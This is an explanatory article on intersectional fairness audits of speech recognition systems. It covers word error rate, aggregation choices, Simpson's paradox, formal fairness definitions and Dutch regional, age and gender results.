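# Intersectional fairness audits of speech recognition

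## Word error rate, speaker groups and the origin of intersectional audits

An intersectional fairness audit of speech recognition measures how many mistakes a speech recogniser makes for groups of people who share several attributes, such as teenage girls from one region or older men with a particular accent. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). People use these systems for captions, dictation and spoken commands to phones. Most audits compare groups on one attribute at a time, such as women with men or children with adults, and average over everything else. Their results can differ from those of an intersectional audit on which groups get worse service.

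The procedure is the same in both. Auditors collect recordings from speakers whose age, gender, region or other attributes they know. A person transcribes the recordings to make the reference transcript, and the recogniser produces its own. A program then counts the differences between the two transcripts, and the auditors compute a score for each group. Most of the awkward choices come in counting the differences and computing the scores.

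### Counting the errors

The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the two transcripts so that the fewest possible edits turn one into the other, and sorts the edits into substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (a word nobody said). Then:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

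Suppose someone says "turn off the light in the hall", which is seven words, and the recogniser outputs "and turn of the light in hall". It has inserted "and", substituted "of" for "off" and deleted the second "the". Three errors in seven words give a WER of 42.9%. A lower WER is better. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a harder example from a telephone call, in which "phone upstairs" came out as "form of stores". That utterance had ten errors in thirteen words, a WER of 76.9%.

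WER can exceed 100%, so it is not the share of words the system got wrong. Each substitution or deletion accounts for one reference word, so together they cannot outnumber the reference words, but there is no limit on insertions. If a child says "stop" and the recogniser outputs "is it top", one substitution and two insertions make three errors against one reference word, and the WER is 300%. A recogniser that output nothing would score 100%.

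Real systems can have a WER above 100%. Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, ran four recognisers on recordings of children reading aloud. One of them, MMS, had a WER of 122.4% for the kindergarten group, including 52.7 percentage points from insertions. Substitutions and deletions contributed about 70 points, so MMS still got roughly three words in ten right. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, had a WER of 84.6% for the same children.

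Before counting errors, auditors usually normalise both texts so that differences in spelling or layout don't count as mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin list the common rules: drop or standardise "uh" and "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" alike, write out numbers, and unify British and American spelling. If one group says "um" more often than another, the decision to keep or drop it changes the gap in WER between them. Auditors also need to check the reference, because people make transcription errors too. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, an old scoring guide from the American standards institute, put the WER of the human-made closed captions in one test collection at 10.3%. WER also gives every word equal weight, however serious the consequences of a mistake for the speaker.

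### From utterances to a group score

A group contains many people, each with many utterances, and there are at least three reasonable ways to summarize their errors in one number. In an invented example, a group has three speakers, one of whom talks far more than the others. Each speaker's utterances all have the same length and the same number of errors.

| Speaker | Utterances | Words | Errors | WER |
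|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| C | 2 | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Pooling all the words gives the group a word error rate of 14.4% (26 errors in 180 words). Averaging the rates of its twelve utterances gives 23.3%, and averaging the rates of its three speakers gives 36.7%.

A second group has three speakers who speak the same amount and each have a WER of 25%. All three methods give this group a WER of 25%. The first group appears better served than the second under the first two methods but much worse served under the third, even though the recogniser and recordings are the same.

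Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue for the third method, the per-speaker average. In their version, auditors average the WER of each person's utterances and then average those personal scores:

group score = (1 / number of speakers) × sum of each speaker's mean utterance WER

Some researchers score by speaker rather than by utterance, for two reasons. Scoring by utterance gives talkative speakers more weight in the group's score. Utterances from one person are also not independent, so a statistical test that treats a thousand clips from five people as a thousand separate observations will greatly overstate the certainty of its results. Other researchers defend scoring by utterance because it is simpler.

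The right choice depends on what the auditor wants to know. Pooling gives the system's error rate on this particular set of recordings, whereas the per-speaker average comes closer to the error rate a member of the group can expect, which is usually what an auditor wants to know. However, the per-speaker average gives speaker B the same weight as speaker A, even though speaker B's ten words are too few for a reliable estimate.

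Utterance averages are also sensitive to utterance length, because short utterances tend to have higher error rates. *Decoding disparities*, a 2024 comparison of recognisers on conversations between nurses and patients at home, reports that one Amazon system had a WER of 86% on utterances under five words and 37% on those over eleven. The main cause was that the system attributed words, even correctly recognised ones, to the wrong speaker when the talk was fast or overlapping. Pooling gives a four-word reply little weight, while an utterance average gives it the same weight as a long explanation. An utterance average will therefore make a group of patients who answer briefly look worse served, even if the system handles replies of any given length equally well for everyone.

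### Accent, dialect and speech format

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect also differs in vocabulary and grammar, so a recogniser that can handle a speaker's pronunciation may still make errors on their words or grammar. Speech format is whether the speaker was reading aloud, talking to a machine or talking with other people.

Error rates depend heavily on the kind of speech. According to Jurafsky and Martin, read speech and speech to machines are fairly easy to recognise, apparently because people slow down and speak more clearly, while conversation is the hardest. They collected rough error rates reported for good systems around 2023 and 2024. The WER was 1.4% on audiobook readings in the easier part of LibriSpeech, a standard test collection. It was 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, 11% on calls between family members, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded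 with distant microphones.

The same list has a figure of 16.2% for interviews with African American speakers. How much of the gap between this and the 1.4% is due to dialect is unclear, because the interviews are conversation and the audiobooks are reading. This is an example of confounding, where a gap appears on one attribute because the groups also differ on something else that affects errors. The 1.4%, the best-known number in the field, is also flattering because it comes from the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, which contains the readers for whom an earlier recogniser had lower error rates.

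The effect of age looks easier to isolate. Singh and colleagues cite WERs for reading aloud of under 2% for adults and about 40% for children, though the recordings come from different collections. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) summarises the physiology that could explain an age effect. Children's voices are higher than adults' and drop as the speech organs grow during the teenage years. In old age, people have less control over those organs, articulate less sharply, pause more and speak more slowly. Women generally have a shorter vocal tract (the passage from the vocal folds to the lips) and lighter vocal folds than men, so their voices are higher and distribute energy differently across frequencies.

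Age, however, combines several possible causes of error. A six-year-old has a small vocal tract, pronounces some words unreliably and produces short utterances, and each of these could cause errors by itself. Singh and colleagues tried to separate such factors with a causal model, a diagram of which factor influences which, whose links they estimated from data. Age itself and the number of words in the recording had the largest effects, followed by background noise and pronunciation ability. Further training on children's speech made the recognisers less sensitive to age and pronunciation, but they remained sensitive to the number of words.

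That result suggests that recognisers struggle with children's voices partly because they are trained on little speech from children, and the same reasoning applies to region and gender. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, groups the causes by when they arise. Some precede any engineering. Society treats certain varieties of a language as correct, and training collections contain more of them. Others come from design choices that look neutral, such as telephone compression, which degrades women's speech more than men's. Still others appear only in use, when a system trained on read speech is applied to spontaneous speech, or when software designed for short pauses cuts off a person who stops to think.

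Researchers haven't found a constant gap between women and men, as one would expect with so many causes at work. In the review by Patel and colleagues, most studies report higher WERs for women, several report no significant difference and others report that recognisers do better with women. Results for age are more consistent, with most studies finding that recognisers do worst with children and best with adults below old age. Herron and colleagues add that in some studies recognisers do better with women in some subgroups of speakers and better with men in others. Statisticians call it an interaction when the size or direction of a gap on one attribute depends on another attribute, and comparing all women with all men can't reveal it.

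### From employment law to face analysis

The idea of looking at crossed groups came from American law. Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined how courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. Her first case concerned a General Motors car plant in St. Louis, and the facts are in the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, none of the women in the plant's seat and upholstery department were Black, and the plant's only Black woman employee was a janitor. The plant hired 137 Black women for production work in 1973. When a recession came in January 1974, the company cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, starting with the most recently hired, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

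Five of them sued, arguing that the seniority rule perpetuated the old exclusion. The trial court found that the company had hired women for years, so it saw no past sex discrimination for the rule to perpetuate. It directed the race claim towards a separate race suit against the same employer. The plaintiffs objected that their claim was specifically about Black women, but the court would consider only "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". The appeal judges did not fully accept this reasoning. They upheld part of the result on other grounds and reversed part.

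Crenshaw argued that the trial court had treated white women as representative of all women and Black men as representative of all Black people. She called this a "single-axis framework", which protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of one of the other two groups. Her claim was about law, feminism and politics, and is much broader than anything an error rate can establish. Auditors took from it the narrower point that a system can look acceptable for women and for Black people while failing Black women.

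Crenshaw also noted in a footnote that a workforce may have too few Black women for a statistically significant sample. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, a Black woman who alleged discrimination in promotions could use statistics only on Black women, not on all women or all Black employees. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of the first-level supervisor posts. The court remarked that promoting two more would have brought them to their expected share, and it found no case to answer. Speech audits have the same problem when a crossed group has only a handful of speakers.

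The audit that carried the idea into AI dealt with faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that label a face as female or male. Existing test sets were no use for the purpose, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for a high share of women in parliament and for contrast in skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers then split into lighter and darker halves. The four crossed groups each made up between 21% and 30% of the set. The tests date from April and May 2017, and the results are history rather than a guide to current products:

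| Share misclassified (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

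Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones. It classified darker-skinned men about as accurately as lighter-skinned men, so the whole gap came from the difference between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. Skin type and gender also interacted in the results for Microsoft's product, where the gap in error rate between women and men was 1.7 percentage points among lighter faces and 14.8 points among darker ones.

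The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and varied less in pose, so photo quality might have explained the gap in error rates between skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis within South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and whose parliament had the widest spread of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This answers the concern about photo quality fairly well, though the percentages in their breakdown imply that the zero error rate for lighter-skinned South African women rests on only about 27 people.

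A speech audit can use the same design, but its scoring is more complicated. Each parliamentarian supplied one portrait, which was labelled correctly or incorrectly, whereas a speaker may supply anything from a few words to hours of talk, in one or more formats, and each utterance has its own WER. This may be partly why speech researchers have been slow to adopt the design. In their 2025 review, Patel and colleagues could cite only five speech recognition studies that considered crossed groups.

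## How comparing one attribute can hide or invent a gap

The WER that an audit reports for women is an average over many kinds of women. If the women in the test set speak two dialects, A and B, then:

WER of women = (share of women who speak A × WER of women who speak A) + (share of women who speak B × WER of women who speak B)

The same identity holds for any group and any way of splitting it into crossed groups. The shares are shares of speakers for the per-speaker average and shares of words for pooled errors. The error rates on the right-hand side depend on the recogniser and the recordings, while the shares depend on whom the auditors recruited. A single-attribute comparison reflects both, so it can hide a gap or produce one, as a few invented examples show.

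### Cancellation

Suppose that a recogniser does well with men and badly with women in dialect A, and the reverse in dialect B, and that the test set has equal numbers of speakers from each of the four groups.

| WER | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Dialect B | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both dialects | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Half of the speakers have three times the word error rate (WER) of the other half, but an auditor who compares only women with men, or only the dialects, finds no gap.

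The gaps cancel completely only when the mix is perfectly even. If 70% of the women spoke dialect A, their average would rise to 24% and a four-point gap would appear, still far smaller than the 20-point gaps inside each dialect. In practice, one would expect partial cancellation like this. Herron and colleagues, for instance, cite audits of Dutch speech recognition in which the gap between regions is widest among children and teenagers and narrowest among older adults, so an average over all ages understates the gap for the young.

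### Dilution

Averages can also hide an intersectional group's results when the group is small. In this example, 50 of the 1,000 speakers are older women, for whom the recogniser works very badly.

| Crossed group | Speakers | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Older women | 50 | 50% |
| Older men | 50 | 15% |
| Younger women | 450 | 15% |
| Younger men | 450 | 15% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 16.75% |

If the recogniser served older women as well as it serves the others, the overall WER would be 15%. Older women's WER of 50% raises the overall figure by only 1.75 points, to 16.75%. Comparing by gender gives 18.5% for women and 15% for men, which looks like a mild problem affecting all women.

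The comparison by age does show a gap, with a word error rate (WER) of 32.5% for older speakers and 15% for younger ones, but the gap comes entirely from older women, who make up half of the older speakers. Older men have the same 15% WER as younger speakers. Older women have a WER of 50%, which the figure for older speakers understates by 17.5 points.

### Confounding and Simpson's paradox

In the third example, the recogniser is equally accurate for women and men within each dialect, but more of the men speak the dialect it recognises less accurately.

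| | WER in harder dialect | WER in easier dialect | Share speaking harder dialect | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 15% | 60% | 30% |
| Women | 40% | 15% | 10% | 17.5% |

The averages differ by 12.5 points, entirely because of dialect. When there is no gap within either dialect, the gap between the averages equals the difference in dialect shares (50 percentage points) times the difference in WER between the dialects (25 points).

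Even a small imbalance in a test set can create a gap between groups. Herron and colleagues imagine a test set in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. If the disease raised a speaker's word error rate (WER) by 45 points, the 4-percentage-point difference in prevalence would by itself make men's average WER 1.8 points higher than women's (0.04 × 45). Real collections can have larger imbalances. In Fair-speech, men had about twice the WER of women and were also far more likely to be African American.

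This kind of confounding is a form of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. In the dialect table, gender and WER are unassociated within each dialect but associated overall. A small change to the table produces a full reversal. If women had a WER of 42% in the harder dialect and 17% in the easier one, they would do two points worse than men in both, but their average of 19.5% would still be far better than the men's 30%. The encyclopedia gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, although it was higher in China within every age group.

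Full reversals are probably uncommon, but an average can be badly misleading without one. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals occurred 3% of the time or less, though it questions how far that applies to real data, which researchers can split in many ways.

A reversal can happen only if the attribute under study is correlated with the one used to split the population. If women and men in a test set speak the two dialects in the same proportions, the overall gap between women and men must lie between the gaps within each dialect, so it can't be a product of dialect differences alone. Balancing a test set therefore protects well against confounding by the balanced attributes, but opposite gaps can still cancel, as they do in the first table, which is perfectly balanced.

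Auditors who can't rebalance the recordings can reweight the results instead. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) propose this for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. For each group, they reweight the whole population to match that group's mix of the suspected confounder, then compare the result with the group's own score. In the dialect example, the whole population reweighted to the men's mix has a WER of 30%, the same as the men's own WER, so dialect explains the entire gap. The results were less clear-cut on real census data, where the recorded characteristics explained differences in performance between racial and ethnic groups better for predicting high income than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

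A gap that disappears under reweighting may still be a fairness problem. The 40% error rate in the harder dialect could reflect something difficult about its sounds or a lack of training speech from its speakers, and reweighting doesn't distinguish between these causes. Pfohl and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily bad model can pass the test. The men's 30% error rate also may not hold outside the test set. If men in the population speak the harder dialect as disproportionately as men in the test set do, they get worse service on average, whatever the cause, but they don't if the test set's 60% is an accident of recruitment.

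Auditors also should not match groups on every variable they have recorded. Short utterances are one reason for children's high error rates, and comparing children with adults only on utterances of equal length removes the effect of that difference. This is reasonable for studying the acoustics of children's voices but misleading for measuring how well the product works for children. The encyclopedia's example is the contraceptive pill, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also reduces the risk of clots by preventing pregnancy, which can cause them. Holding pregnancy fixed hides the second effect. The statistics look the same whether the third variable is a confounder or a step on the causal path, so the auditor has to know something about the causes to tell which it is.

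### Measuring an interaction

In a two-by-two table, the interaction is the difference between two differences:

interaction = (WER of women in B − WER of men in B) − (WER of women in A − WER of men in A)

For the cancellation table, this gives (10 − 30) − (30 − 10) = −40 points. The result is 35 points for the dilution table, using older and younger speakers instead of the dialects, and zero for the confounding table. For Microsoft's product in *Gender Shades*, it was 14.8 − 1.7 = 13.1 points.

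Health researchers get the same number by rearranging the formula above. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of gender and education in northern Sweden, measures the gap between highly educated men, the most privileged group, and women with little education. It also measures the gaps that come from changing only gender or only education. Subtracting these two single gaps from the joint one gives the interaction, which *Languishing in the crossroad?*, a review of research on mental health, calls the excess intersectional disparity. It is how much worse (or better) the doubly disadvantaged group does than one would predict by adding up the two disadvantages.

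Groups can get very different service even when the interaction is zero. Suppose men and women have WERs of 10% and 20% in dialect A, and 25% and 35% in dialect B. The gender gap is ten points in both dialects, so there is no interaction, but women in B still have three and a half times the WER of men in A. *Understanding unequal ageing* makes this point about health, where differences between crossed groups are typically large and mostly additive. It argues that an interaction term of zero doesn't by itself refute intersectionality.

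Whether an audit finds an interaction also depends on the scale. In the same numbers, women have twice the WER of men in dialect A but only 1.4 times in dialect B, so an auditor who compares ratios will find an interaction, while one who compares percentage points will not. Herron and colleagues express a gap as a percentage of the average WER of the people compared. With equal numbers of women and men, the gap is 67% in A and 33% in B. Neither scale is wrong, but an audit that reports an interaction needs to state which one it used.

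The right calculation depends on why the auditor is crossing attributes. To find the worst-served people, Herron and colleagues cross every recorded attribute and rank the resulting groups by error rate. Confounding matters little here, because a WER of 50% means the recogniser serves older women badly whether or not their age or gender is the cause. To isolate the effect of gender, they compare women and men who match on all the other recorded attributes, repeat this for each combination of those attributes, and test whether the average gap differs from zero. This controls for confounding by those attributes, but gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out in the average. In the first table, the gender gaps are +20 and −20 points, which average to zero, so an audit should report the separate gaps too.

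### Formal definitions and their guarantees

Computer scientists have tried to define fairness so that a system can't pass just by doing well on each attribute separately. Most of this work concerns classifiers, systems that make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example of the pattern in the cancellation table. In a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, a classifier accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, but no Black women or white men.

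A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint on single attributes while violating it for combinations of them. Researchers named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party, and found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments in 2019 showed that common techniques for making classifiers fair often met the constraint on single attributes but substantially violated it for combinations.

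Their definition requires the following of every group in a chosen collection:

share of the population in the group × |acceptance rate of the group − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

A smaller γ makes the test stricter. A second version uses false positives, the people a classifier wrongly accepts. Neither version was written for speech, but replacing the acceptance rate with WER gives a usable test for a recogniser.

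The definition protects small groups least because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the speakers. If that product can be at most γ, a group's WER can differ from the overall WER by up to γ divided by its share. With γ at 2 points, a group that makes up half of the speakers can be 4 points from the overall WER, and a group that makes up 5% can be 40 points from it. The older women in the dilution table would pass, since 5% of their 33.25-point gap is 1.66 points. The groups in the cancellation table would fail, at 2.5 points, although none of them has a WER above 30%. Kearns and colleagues had a fair reason to include group size, since nobody can estimate the rate of a tiny group reliably.

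They also explain why the collection of groups has to be limited. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong, and any recogniser has a set of speakers with the worst scores. The auditor should therefore define groups by recorded attributes before looking at the errors. Even then, the number of groups grows quickly. Five attributes with two values each give 32 groups that combine all five, and 242 when groups that combine fewer are included. Kearns and colleagues proved that with many attributes, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a violation in every case, though ordinary machine-learning methods often find one in practice. A typical speech audit has few enough attributes to check every group, and the number of speakers limits it far more than computing power does.

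In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) objected to the weighting by size because minorities are often most exposed to discrimination. Their alternative extends a guideline in American employment law that treats a group's rate of favourable outcomes being less than 80% of another's as evidence of adverse impact. For every pair of crossed groups and every possible outcome, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε. If ε is zero, all groups have equal chances, and if it is 1.1, one group can have three times the chance of another.

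Foulds and colleagues had decisions such as loans and admissions in mind, so applying their measure to recognition errors is an adaptation. The simplest version is:

ε = ln(highest WER of any crossed group / lowest WER of any crossed group)

This is looser than the original, which would also compare how often the recogniser gets words right. WER isn't a probability, since it can exceed 100%. For fairness definitions built on yes-or-no outcomes, Lin and colleagues suggest either counting the utterances whose WER exceeds some threshold or judging the transcript piece by piece. The simple version is enough to show how the measure behaves. It gives 1.10 for the cancellation table and 1.20 for the dilution table, and the second figure would be the same whether older women were 1% of the speakers or 25%.

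The most useful result in their paper is that a limit on the ratio between crossed groups also holds for every single attribute and every smaller combination. By the weighted-average identity, the averages for women and men both fall between those of the best and worst crossed groups, so the ratio between women and men can't exceed the ratio between those extremes. In the confounding table, the extremes are 40% and 15%, a ratio of 2.67, and the ratio between men and women is 1.71. The argument uses only averaging, so it works for WER as well as for probabilities.

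Small gaps on each attribute alone do not guarantee a small gap across their combinations. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions data in which one gender has the better chance of admission within each of two races but the worse chance overall. Their measure of disparity, ε, is 0.23 for gender alone and 0.87 for race alone, but 1.51 for the combinations of gender and race.

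Causes can't be inferred from ε, whether it is low or high. For known confounders, Foulds and colleagues offer a variant that applies the limit separately within each value of the confounder, for instance within each university department. They state as a theorem that a system meeting this limit also meets it overall. The confounding table is a counterexample. Women and men have identical WERs within each dialect, so ε is zero there, yet women average 30% and men 17.5%. The theorem also requires that the groups have the same mix of the confounder. Without that condition, an auditor who finds parity in every dialect can't conclude that women and men get equal service on average.

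Because the measure is a ratio, it also doesn't reflect how good the service is. WERs of 1% and 3% give the same ε as WERs of 20% and 60%. A developer could even lower ε by making the recogniser worse for everyone. For example, adding 20 points to WERs of 10% and 30% cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.67. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) criticises the measure for this and proposes a score that combines the relative gap between groups with the absolute performance of the worst-off group. Users of the score choose how much weight to give each part.

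## Dutch speech by region, age, gender and speech format

Dutch researchers have published some of the most detailed error rates for crossed groups. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) tested a recogniser on speakers who differed in region, age, gender and native language, in two speech formats. In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests with two more recognisers and added significance tests. Their appendix contains a real case that nearly matches the invented cancellation table, in which opposite gender gaps cancel out.

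### The speakers and the recognisers

The recordings come from Jasmin-CGN, a collection of about 115 hours of speech from the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The speakers read texts aloud and held a dialogue with a machine. The native speakers are divided as follows, with female speakers listed first and male speakers second.

| | West | Transitional | North | South | Flanders |
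|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children (7–11) | 0, 0 | 15, 14 | 11, 11 | 9, 11 | 23, 19 |
| Teenagers (12–16) | 9, 11 | 2, 2 | 10, 10 | 10, 9 | 22, 21 |
| Older adults (65+) | 13, 5 | 9, 8 | 13, 4 | 10, 6 | 21, 16 |

There are also 53 non-native children and teenagers (28 girls, 25 boys) and 45 non-native adults (28 women, 17 men).

The table includes no children from the west and only four teenagers from the transitional region. More importantly, Jasmin-CGN has no native speakers between 17 and 64, the ages for which recognisers usually work best. When Feng and colleagues call teenagers the best-recognised group, they are therefore comparing them only with children and older adults.

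Feng and colleagues trained two recognisers on 423 hours of speech from 2,863 adults in the Netherlands, aged 18 to 65, with no Flemish speech. The hybrid recogniser has separate models for speech sounds and likely word sequences, while the end-to-end recogniser uses one network for most of the conversion from audio to text. Their WERs were 6.3% and 6.6%, respectively, on broadcast news from the same collection as the training speech, and 19.6% and 21.6% on native Dutch speakers reading aloud in Jasmin-CGN. Different recording conditions may explain some of the increase, so the researchers compared groups only within Jasmin-CGN.

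### Girls and boys in the south

With the hybrid recogniser, Dutch girls reading aloud had a WER of 25.6% and Dutch boys 25.9%. An audit that stopped there would report that gender makes no difference among children. Here are the same children by region:

| WER, reading aloud | Girls | Boys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitional | 21.9% | 25.5% | 23.8% |
| North | 26.3% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| South | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.6% |
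| All three regions | 25.6% | 25.9% | 25.8% |

Boys did worse by almost four points in two regions, and girls did worse by ten points in the third. By the formula for an interaction, the south differs from the transitional region by 10.2 − (−3.6) = 13.8 points. Averaging the regional figures by number of speakers gives 25.7% for girls and 25.6% for boys, so the gaps cancel almost exactly. (The published averages differ slightly from these, presumably because some children recorded more speech than others.)

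Comparing regions alone is no more informative. The south has both the highest and the lowest WER of the six groups, but its average falls between those of the other two regions. An auditor using regional averages to find badly served children would therefore pick the north.

All of these results come from nine girls and eleven boys. One way to check the gap is to see whether it persists with a different recogniser or speech format. The next table gives the girls' WER minus the boys', in percentage points, for all three recognisers that Feng and colleagues tested over the two studies.

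| Recogniser and format | Transitional | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 hybrid, reading | −4.9 | −4.5 | +10.9 |
| 2021 hybrid, to a machine | −3.0 | −3.7 | +8.3 |
| 2023 hybrid, reading | −3.6 | −3.9 | +10.2 |
| 2023 hybrid, to a machine | +1.2 | +1.4 | +7.7 |
| 2023 end-to-end, reading | −1.9 | −4.4 | +11.6 |
| 2023 end-to-end, to a machine | −0.7 | −2.7 | +5.0 |

Recognition was worse for southern girls than for southern boys in all six rows, by 5 to 12 points, so a quirk of one recogniser or one reading text is an unlikely explanation. The consistency is much weaker evidence about southern girls in general, because every row concerns the same twenty children and all three recognisers were trained on the same collection of adult speech. If a few of the nine girls were younger than the boys, or read haltingly, all six rows would show this gap.

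Two findings hint that something of the kind happened. First, the gap is smaller in each recogniser's machine dialogue than in its reading, as one would expect if reading skill were part of the cause. Second, the later recognisers did not have higher WERs for southern girls or women at other ages. With the 2023 hybrid, southern teenage girls had a WER of 12.6% in reading, compared with 15.5% for the boys, and older southern women had a WER seven points lower than older southern men. A dialect feature peculiar to southern female speakers ought to appear at more than one age. Neither finding is conclusive, but a recruiting accident seems at least as likely as a real regional pattern.

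Feng and colleagues did not test whether the gender gap depends on region, so the southern gap has no p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ). They used one-way analyses of variance, which test whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation between individual speakers would explain. They ran these separately within each age group, comparing women with men in one set of tests and regions with each other in another. It would not be fair to test the southern gap now as though someone had predicted it, because each recogniser and format offers fourteen comparisons between female and male speakers of one age and region, and with groups this small, some gaps will be large by chance. The biggest gap in the hybrid results is among older adults from the west talking to a machine, where the five men had a WER of 37.8%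 and the women 22.6%.

One of the published significant results probably also depends on the southern children. When children talked to a machine, the hybrid recogniser did 3.0 points worse on girls than on boys (p = 0.041), the only significant gap against female speakers in the Dutch results. Weighting by speakers and leaving out the south shrinks the gap from about 3.1 points to 1.4.

In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues tested for significance using one WER per speaker, and the degrees of freedom they report match the number of people (61 for the 63 Dutch teenagers, 66 for the 68 older adults). Herron and colleagues were therefore wrong about this study when they suspected that the significance claims were based on the number of recordings or hours, which would have made it far too easy to find significant differences. They were right that some conclusions rest on very few speakers.

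### How the gender gap changes with age

When the Dutch regions are pooled, male speakers' disadvantage grows with age. In reading aloud, the hybrid recogniser's word error rate (WER) was higher for male than for female speakers by 0.3 points among children, 2.5 among teenagers and 5.1 among older adults. The end-to-end recogniser's gaps were −0.5, 3.2 and 5.3 points, where a negative value means a lower WER for male speakers. In speech to a machine, the gaps were −3.0, 1.5 and 5.1 points for the hybrid recogniser and −0.4, 3.7 and 6.5 for the end-to-end recogniser.

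The hybrid's 2.5-point gap among teenage readers was significant (p = 0.022), but its 5.1-point gap among older readers was not. Feng and colleagues noted in 2021 that reading WERs varied more among older adults than among teenagers, and that some speakers with WERs above 50%, possibly people over 75, articulated poorly. The older group also has 45 women but only 23 men. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence against a real gap, and with the end-to-end recogniser the gap among older readers was significant (p = 0.046).

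Region could confound the gender gap in older adults' read speech, since 29% of the older women but only 17% of the older men came from the north, where recognition was best. Giving each Dutch region equal weight reduces the gap only slightly, from 5.0 points to 4.3. The gap also varies by region. Older men did worse than older women by 8.6 points in the west and 6.9 in the south, but slightly better in the transitional region.

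The training set had 230 hours of speech from men and 193 from women, so a shortage of male training speech can't explain why recognition was worse for men.

Herron and colleagues, who cite the Dutch studies as a model of intersectional analysis, write that the gender gap is smallest among children. This is true of both recognisers' results on reading and of the end-to-end system's results on machine dialogues. In the hybrid system's results on machine dialogues, however, the children's gap was twice the teenagers' and in the opposite direction. Even where the children's gap is the smallest, the overall figure hides the gap in the south.

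They also write that the age gap is largest for women, but this depends on the ages and speech format compared. For read speech, the hybrid model's WER was 12.8 points higher for girls than for teenage girls and 10.6 points higher for boys than for teenage boys, so the gap between children and teenagers was wider among female speakers. The gap between older adults and teenagers was wider among male speakers, at 6.7 points against 4.1. Between the best and worst age groups for each gender, the gap was wider among female speakers for reading, but wider among male speakers for speech to a machine, at 10.3 points against 9.5.

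### Reading aloud and talking to a machine

Speech format changes which age group fares worst. With the hybrid recogniser, the WER for native Dutch children rose from 25.8% in reading to 30.0% in speech to a machine, while the WER for older adults rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. For teenagers, it rose from 14.0% to 22.8%. A developer who audited only reading would have worked on children's speech and considered older adults' errors a minor problem.

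Feng and colleagues listened informally to a few of the children and suggested that the reading recordings were unusually hard to recognize because they contained loud speech and many hesitations. If so, the reading results overstate how much of the children's disadvantage comes from their voices.

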